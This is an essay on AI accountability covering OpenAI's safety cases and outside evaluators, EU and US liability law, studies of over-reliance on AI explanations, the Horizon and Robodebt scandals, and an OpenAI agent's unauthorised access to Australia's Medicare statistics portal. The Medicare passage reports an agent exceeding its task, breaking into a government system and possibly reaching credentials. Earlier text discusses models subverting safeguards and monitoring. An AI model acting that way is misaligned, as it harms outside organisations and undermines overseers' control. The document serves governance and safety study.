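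In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use or from internal use to release. Outsiders can't yet judge how good the cases are. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. The doubt is reasonable, because a list of precautions becomes a safety case only when somebody argues that they are enough. Here that means showing that the containment will hold against a model whose abilities nobody knows until it has finished training.

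OpenAI has also let outsiders in. On 16 November it signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to examine four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The OpenAI claims that Apollo checks look very much like the supporting claims of a safety case, and Apollo didn't write the argument. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Thezvi also objects that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same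 access as employees.

All of this is voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but the accord isn't legally enforceable either. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since called for industry-wide limits that would require developers to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The company argued for common rules partly because its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

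### Legal duties and their dates

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. It doesn't require a safety case or an outside audit. OpenAI (2026) has a separate Frontier Governance Framework for its legal obligations, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them.

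Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits. Under an audit duty, unlike under OpenAI's agreements, the company can't choose to skip an audit when relations worsen or money runs short. How much an audit establishes will still depend on what the auditor may see and whether there is a standard precise enough to audit against. An auditor who has only the company's own framework can confirm only that the company followed it.

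The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The Act's high-risk duties depend on what a system is for, and cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring, as well as safety components in many regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, keep technical documents and automatic logs, give users adequate instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and security.

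These duties apply differently to learned and written systems. A model that learned from past loans to score applicants would be high-risk. The short hand-written rule that refuses anyone with a low income or a past default would probably fall outside the Act, which isn't meant to cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. A bad rule can do as much harm as a bad model, though the bad rule is easier to find.

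The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards for meeting them weren't ready. The National Law Review reported in July that an amending law had postponed the duties. Those for the listed uses, including credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The requirements apply to aircraft indirectly, through EASA's rules.

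For most of the listed uses, the provider will assess its own system and must repeat the assessment if it later makes a substantial change. For systems that keep learning in use, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment, much as the FDA does with its change control plans.

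## How guarantees and explanations affect people's reliance on a system

Many approved systems depend on a person to catch their mistakes. A pilot decides whether to follow the network that recommends a cruising altitude, and the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow for human oversight. Oversight adds safety only if people can tell good advice from bad, and guarantees and explanations can make them better or worse at this.

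Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Warranted reliance is the behavior of following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Someone who follows wrong advice is over-relying on the system.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and is right a fraction *a* of the time. If its users accept a share *c* of its right answers and a share *w* of its wrong ones, and give the opposite answer whenever they reject one, their accuracy is

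*ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*).

Suppose a system is right 80% of the time, and its users accept 90% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Their accuracy is 82%. If an explanation makes them readier to agree, so that they accept 95% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones, their accuracy is still 82%, though they may well feel better informed. With a system that is right only half the time, the same explanation would cut their accuracy from 70% to 62.5%. Experimenters therefore have to record what people do with right and wrong advice separately, because a questionnaire about trust would not show the difference.

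### Seeing the formula and missing the error

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch more of a model's errors when they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a formula fitted to past sales. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. In its simplest version, the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

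Seeing the simple formula helped people predict its output. But it didn't make them follow the formula more closely on ordinary apartments, where they would have done better to accept its price than to adjust it. The experiments also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, which the formula overprices because the two extra bathrooms add $700,000. Surprisingly, in the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't.

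In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and both groups corrected the error about equally. In the fourth, the difference returned, but it disappeared when a message pointed out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. But they had used the formula themselves to work out which apartments it would overprice, so transparency can help an engineer look for faults even if it doesn't help a user decide a single case.

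### People and AI deciding together

Several earlier studies found that explanations made people more accurate, but in those studies the AI alone would have been more accurate than the people it assisted. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) chose tasks on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 online workers to judge beer reviews, book reviews or law-school admission questions. After screening, about 100 remained in each condition. On beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82% accuracy and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw an explanation reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance.

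The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's mistakes than people who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot those mistakes unaided, and Bansal and colleagues think people may have become wary after seeing a few obvious errors. Explanations chosen by a human expert were not significantly better than automatic ones.

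Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Neither explanations nor displays of confidence made a significant difference.

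Whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate, AI 73%, and the two together only 69%. People who are bad at a task are probably also bad at judging when to overrule the machine. These experiments used older models, and their results varied widely. But newer models outperform people at more tasks, so giving a person the final say may now lower accuracy more often.

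### Language models that argue for their answers

The explanations in Bansal and colleagues' review tasks were highlighted words. A language model can instead write a fluent argument, which may persuade people more. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers the researchers had prepared using language models from 2024. Half the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted them.

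| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted the wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as they had with older systems. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Some explanations were inconsistent. For example, one included the claim that over two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent.

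*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with a model that reasons at length before answering. Five groups of 25 high-school graduates saw answers to science and mathematics problems that were mostly too hard for them. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 60.4% of right answers and 54.2% of wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer accepted more of both, 74.0% of right answers and 58.0% of wrong ones. Those who saw arguments for and against it accepted 67.7% of right answers and 46.9% of wrong ones, the lowest acceptance of wrong answers in any group.

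Palod and colleagues also conclude that the model's own reasoning trace makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures don't support this. People who saw the trace accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, and people who saw no explanation accepted almost the same share of wrong ones. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of two-sided arguments could be due to chance. Which explanation works best also depends on how often the model is right. If people behaved the same way with a model that is right 90% of the time, they would be 72% accurate with traces and 66% accurate with two-sided arguments, but 90% accurate if they accepted every answer.

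People may also judge a model's reasoning by whether they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that readers' trust in a chain of thought depended mostly on this agreement, even when the reasoning contained an error.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Explanations have reduced over-reliance in some experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice, because people don't check an AI's answer when checking seems to take more effort than it's worth. In five studies, 731 participants tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. When the task was hard and the explanation was easy to understand, people over-relied less if they saw an explanation than if they saw only the AI's answer. Explanations that were harder to understand helped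 less. A larger bonus for correct answers also reduced over-reliance.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld have argued that explanations improve people's decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. A route drawn on a maze works like a certificate, since following it is much easier than finding it. Highlighted words in a beer review save little effort, because a careful judge still has to read the whole review. The results of Kim and colleagues fit this argument, since a reader can check a source or notice that two statements conflict.

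Users' preferences are a poor guide to which explanations make checking easier. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning in six formats, sometimes with a planted error. Participants preferred formats that set out a plan or split the problem into parts, but they found errors better in plain step-by-step reasoning. With the formats they preferred, they more often mistook correct reasoning for faulty reasoning, and they tended to have high trust and little willingness to check.

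Designers can also keep the explanation the same and change what the user does. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes two main approaches: making users consider the evidence for themselves and showing them how certain the model is. Asking people for their own estimate first, as in the third apartment experiment, is a simple way to make them consider the evidence.

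### How people read "verified" and "95% confident"

Researchers have done far less work on how people interpret guarantees. For *Are Users More Willing to Use Formally Verified Password Managers?*, Carreira, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people who had tried a prototype with a green icon beside each feature that developers could formally verify. Six correctly identified the password generator and storage as verified. Three thought the icon covered the whole product, one of them because it appeared in several places. In a later survey of 200 people, Carreira and colleagues found that users consider verification desirable. But a user who thinks a proof covers everything has no reason to worry about the unverified parts, where testers of verified systems have found most of the bugs.

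Developers can make a similar mistake, and *P³* (2026) warns of misplaced trust in AI-written code that has been proved correct only against a weak specification. In *Can Large Language Models Help Students Prove Software Correctness?* (2025), 14 students used ChatGPT alongside an automatic program verifier. Seven trusted ChatGPT and seven didn't. Two of those who trusted it did so because the verifier could check its suggestions. The students' trust did not always match how well they had done with ChatGPT.

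*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) cites one study in which trust labels on AI made people trust it more and another that found no increase in trust. Neither result would show that labels help people reject wrong outputs.

People often misread statistical claims. In 2014, Rink Hoekstra and colleagues showed 120 researchers and 442 first-year students a 95% confidence interval with six false statements about it. On average, both groups endorsed more than three. One statement was that the true value had a 95% chance of lying in the interval. Thinking that a system that passed its tests has a 95% chance of meeting the bound is a similar mistake.

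People may still benefit from a guarantee they can't interpret exactly. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared conformal sets, which grow when the model is unsure, with sets of fixed size that contained the right answer equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets, perhaps because they could tell from a large set that a case was hard. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) cautions that researchers still lack a clear account of how such sets compare with other ways of showing uncertainty.

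### Whether proven accuracy is enough

If explanations often fail to help people catch errors, good test results may be enough. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors may use a system nobody can explain if studies have confirmed its accuracy for the task. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and scientists are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. A plausible explanation can also be worse than none. Drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack made sense in theory, but a trial in the late 1980s found that some of them increased deaths.

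Juan Durán, writing with Nico Formanek in 2018 and Karin Jongsma in 2021, argues more generally that people are justified in believing a computer's result if the process behind it reliably gives correct ones. Verification and validation, robustness tests, expert knowledge and a record of past successes and failures can be evidence of this reliability. If a second algorithm explained the result, people would need a reason to trust that algorithm too. Durán and Jongsma add that even when a result is reliable, what a doctor should do also depends on what the patient values.

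A model can be accurate for a reason that makes it dangerous to use. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. One model was a set of readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Patients with asthma had died less often because hospitals gave them intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided against using it because it might have learned the same pattern, or others that they couldn't see. London could correctly reply that nobody had tested the models on the decision they were meant to guide, but the researchers realised the danger because they could read the rule.

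People also want reasons so they can contest a decision. Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people need explanations to advocate for themselves, by changing what they do or showing that a decision was mistaken. However accurate a lender's model is, an applicant whose file wrongly lists a default can't correct it without learning that the default counted against them. London's argument is therefore strongest where patients and doctors agree on the goal and can soon see whether the system was right. It is much weaker for loans and bail, where the person affected may dispute the criteria. Rudin's advice to use a readable model wherever it is accurate enough would often avoid the need to choose between accuracy and explanation.

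### Whether AI faces a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge gives reasons for a sentence, but nobody asks for a record of the judge's brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues would likewise ask automated systems for reasons instead of details of the systems' internal workings.

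There is good evidence that people are less transparent than they seem. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked 120 people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. They sometimes secretly switched the photographs before asking people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed one, they often gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some of those reasons fitted only the face they had rejected. In 2021, Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge found that people thought they understood a doctor's diagnosis of skin cancer better than an algorithm's, although they understood both about equally poorly.

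The double standard does not always affect what people do. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told one group that the formula's predictions came from a human expert, whose reasoning participants couldn't see. That group followed the predictions no more closely than people who thought a black-box model had made them.

Some differences between people and AI justify asking more of AI. One model used in a thousand branches repeats the same mistake in all of them, while a thousand loan officers make different mistakes. People can guess how a colleague will handle a strange case because they think in similar ways, but they have much less basis for guessing what a neural network will do. AI can also meet some demands that people can't. An engineer can rerun a model on the same application with only the applicant's age changed, but a judge who has already decided a case can't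 forget it and start again. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh also argued in 2022 that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that an AI system's opacity is a weak objection to using it if the person it would replace is just as opaque. But it doesn't follow that AI needs no more scrutiny than a person, especially when the extra scrutiny consists of tests that a person could never take.

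## Who answers for a failure, and with what evidence

People harmed by a computer system may want an explanation, compensation, or punishment for whoever was at fault, and they need evidence to get any of these. Investigators can read the code of written software and compare it with the specification, which should make evidence easier to get. For years, though, this did little to help the victims of two of the worst software scandals, in Britain and Australia.

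### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

In 1999 the UK Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Sub-postmasters, who run local branches under contract, had to cover any shortfall that Horizon showed, and some of the shortfalls didn't exist. One bug could make Horizon record a cash transfer several times if the screen froze and the user kept pressing a key. In 2015 it recorded a transfer of £8,000 four times, so one branch appeared to be £24,000 short. By then the Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of sub-postmasters, mostly for theft or false accounting, based on Horizon's figures.

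Until 2000, anyone using a computer's records as evidence in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, on the advice of the Law Commission. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, explains that once a defendant shows that the software may have malfunctioned, the other side has to prove that it didn't.

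That demand is harder to meet than it seems, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held the evidence of malfunction. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports that the Post Office knew of bugs that a sub-postmaster could not have noticed, and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. The Law Commission had wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either visible to the operator or caused by the operator's typing mistakes. The Post Office had argued for the repeal.

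In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained many bugs and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament quashed most of the rest by statute in 2024. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions in total, while Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that the government introduced the law to overturn about 900. In the first volume of his official inquiry's report, published in July 2025, Sir Wyn Williams found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon system could make errors. The Post Office nevertheless maintained that Horizon's data were always accurate.

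In January 2025, the government asked whether to change the presumption. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, officials blamed the wrongful convictions on deliberate failures to question and disclose evidence, which no new presumption could prevent. They also worried that having to prove every device worked would slow trials. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) replied in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that software developers and prosecutors should have to prove a system's reliability. They also want prosecutors to treat the known errors of probabilistic tools, such as face recognition, as important evidence for the defence.

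The consultation closed in April 2025. The official page for *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) still lists no outcome, so the presumption appears to remain in force. Bringing back the old rule, section 69, might not be enough, because the Post Office also prosecuted people over Capture, an earlier accounting program from the 1990s, while that rule still applied. In May 2026 the Post Office confirmed that it would contest their appeals, although its chairman had told members of Parliament that he favoured quashing such convictions by law.

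### An unlawful rule that anyone could check

Horizon's bugs were hard to see from outside, but Robodebt's fault was in simple arithmetic. The Australian government used Robodebt from 2015 to look for welfare recipients who had under-reported their income. If a person didn't supply details such as old payslips, the system took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

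Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income is $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. The system would treat them as having earned $1,000 in each fortnight on benefits, although they had correctly reported no earnings, and demand repayment. The law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average could not prove a debt.

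Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before Australia's Robodebt scheme began, that its method of calculating debts could be unlawful. The scheme continued until a court case in November 2019, in which the government conceded that one debt calculated this way was unlawful. By then it had wrongly collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission into the scheme, called it "neither fair nor legal" in her 2023 report. She found that officials had put the proposal to ministers without making its legal problem clear, and had later misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government. In 2024 a separate inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times. The national anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred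 to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025, almost ten years after the scheme began.

In both cases, investigators could eventually establish what had gone wrong because the rules were readable. But the rules' readability didn't force anyone to disclose the evidence or act on it, and people without the records had to prove that the computer was wrong.

### The responsibility gap

Machine learning can make it harder to establish who is responsible for a failure. An engineer can trace a duplicated cash transfer to particular instructions, but a trained network's mistake may depend on thousands of parameters that no one chose. Even a developer who tested the network carefully may not have foreseen the mistake. The data, the model and the final product also often belong to different organisations.

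Suppose a lender's model wrongly refuses a nurse a loan because her income varies from month to month. One company sold the loan histories used to train the model, but never claimed that they represented shift workers. A second company trained the model and promised only a certain average accuracy. The lender relied on that promise and set the cutoff score for refusals. Each of the three can blame the others, a problem of "many hands" that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described for ordinary software in 1996. The same problem arose with Horizon, where Fujitsu ran the software and the Post Office brought the prosecutions.

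In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about how it will behave and have enough control over it. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer answers for design faults, and the operator answers for using it against the instructions. But a machine that learns in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither can predict or fully control the result. One of his examples is a planetary rover that learns which ground it can cross and then drives into a hole. Matthias concluded that nobody can fairly be blamed for such accidents, so society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

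One reply is that people choose to build and deploy these machines, and can answer for that choice. A tiger's keeper can be responsible for a bite without having known whom the tiger would bite. A company that sells a system knowing that nobody can predict all its behaviour has likewise taken a risk with other people's safety. Deborah Johnson argued in 2015 that a responsibility gap isn't inevitable, because people also decide how to assign responsibility for new technology.

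Matthias's argument best fits systems that keep learning in use, which regulators mostly exclude from safety-critical products for now. Networks with fixed parameters can also surprise their developers, but the developers decide how much to test them and where to allow their use. That control is a convincing reason to make developers explain a failure and pay for it, but a less convincing reason to blame them. If a company tested thoroughly, watched for problems and still met a failure that no reasonable person would have expected, punishing one of its engineers would be unfair. It would be just as unfair to punish a careful programmer whose code failed in a way nobody could have expected.

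### Compensation without proof of fault

To get compensation under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), an injured person has to prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and the EU's 1985 rules still cover older ones.

Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or over the internet, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after the sale. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that arise later from software or updates under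 its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. It therefore can't escape liability just because the system learned its dangerous behaviour after the sale.

Suppose a heating controller learns a family's habits and turns itself off while they are away in January, and the pipes freeze and burst. The family doesn't have the controller's records and couldn't interpret its parameters. Once they present enough evidence to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the controller was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the controller broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

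Even with the manufacturer's records, the family may find it excessively difficult to prove exactly what went wrong, particularly if the technology is complex. In that case, if the family shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption with evidence. In the Horizon trials, by contrast, the presumption favoured the organisation that had the evidence.

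Manufacturers also keep a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though member states may restrict it. Courts will have to decide whether this defence covers a fault in a network that no known test would have revealed. If they allow it often, part of Matthias's gap will return, because some people harmed by such faults will not be compensated.

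The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it wouldn't have helped Robodebt's victims with their false debts and wouldn't help the nurse. The European Commission proposed separate rules for claims that someone was at fault in using AI, but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

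### A verdict against Tesla

In the United States, product liability depends mainly on state law. The best-known verdict on a learned driving system concerns a 2019 crash in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was driving a Tesla using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, when he dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

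In August 2025 a federal jury found the driver, McGee, 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jurors decided that the design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately, and they didn't have to find a faulty parameter to do so. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and did too little to keep their attention on the road. The verdict fits the view that a company answers for how it deploys a system.

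The car had sent crash data to Tesla within minutes, but the company said for years that it couldn't find the data. A specialist working for the plaintiffs eventually recovered a copy from the car's computer. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, though the verdict was still subject to appeal.

### The right to an explanation

A person who is refused a loan or a phone contract usually has no injury to sue over. But if the decision was automated, EU data protection law gives them some right to an explanation, in the form of "meaningful information about the logic involved". In Case C-203/22, an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet rated the customer a bad risk.

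The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company that makes an automated decision about a person must explain to them the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It might be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

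The ruling applies to both written and learned systems. A lender using a short credit rule could tell a customer that the application would have succeeded without the past default. With a neural network, the lender can establish the same kind of fact by changing the input and running the model again, which is safer than relying on an attribution method. The customer may still be unable to tell whether the explanation is true, so a regulator's or court's power to inspect the system matters as much as the right to an explanation.

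That right covers decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person bases on a high-risk system's output. If the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it depends on the high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed. For credit scoring and most of the other listed uses, it should therefore take practical effect on 2 December 2027.

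### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

An AI agent can also harm an organisation that never bought it or agreed to its use. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of earlier agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff didn't see the message for almost 36 hours, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

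The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, held OpenAI responsible and complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman, about the delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Kwon agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email.

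OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, although the Associated Press says this is unclear. The federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. According to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to Parliament that companies can still choose whether to report such incidents. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them.

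In November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, but did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) sets out the main recommendations. The government is to consider mandatory reporting within a time limit, and legal protection for developers who promptly disclose incidents and near misses. It will also examine a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that don't take reasonable steps to stop a model they developed from doing harm. Such an offence would be a legal answer to Matthias's argument, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone foresaw what the model did. The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

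### What logs can establish

OpenAI's records of the run could show the agent's task, which sites it tried and when, and what it received, so they could help establish that nobody had told it to break in. The portal's logs could independently confirm the times and requests. Neither source could show whether OpenAI should have expected this behaviour, which depends on what its staff knew from earlier tests and incidents. The emails and text messages were better evidence of who knew what and when.

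It is also hard to prove from a log that something didn't happen. OpenAI said in its first email that its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, such as passwords. A later iTnews headline, *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal*, contradicts the part about credentials. A company may find no evidence because its records are incomplete or its search missed something, so outsiders need access to the records themselves.

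*Incident Analysis for AI Agents (2025)* points out that public incident reports usually leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's chain of thought or browser history, that investigators need to understand what happened. It recommends that developers keep these records and share them with investigators on request. A chain of thought may show that an agent considered a restriction before bypassing it, but it isn't a reliable account of what caused the action.

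A good log lets an engineer repeat the decision. For the transformer that displays the highest of four server-room temperatures, the log must record the four readings, the answer and the exact version of the parameters. If one reading stayed at 20 degrees while its room overheated, the engineer could confirm that the network had answered correctly for the readings it received, then check the sensor. An agent's log must also record the agent's instructions, any random choices and everything that websites sent back, because the websites may have changed since. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advises organisations to log agents' actions and outcomes and to be able to interrupt the agents.

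Investigators also need to know that nobody has altered the log. Engineers can store a short fingerprint with each entry, calculated from that entry and the fingerprint before it. Anyone who changes an old entry then has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and an outsider who holds a copy of the latest one will see that it no longer matches. This method would have exposed undisclosed changes to old entries in a sub-postmaster's accounts, but not the bug that recorded one transfer four times, because those false entries were in the log from the start.

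Logs also have to be kept long enough to serve as evidence. The AI Act will require companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. Under the Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but generally no more than ten years after the product reached the market. A company could therefore lawfully delete its logs long before a claim arrives, and a court can order it to disclose only the evidence it still has.
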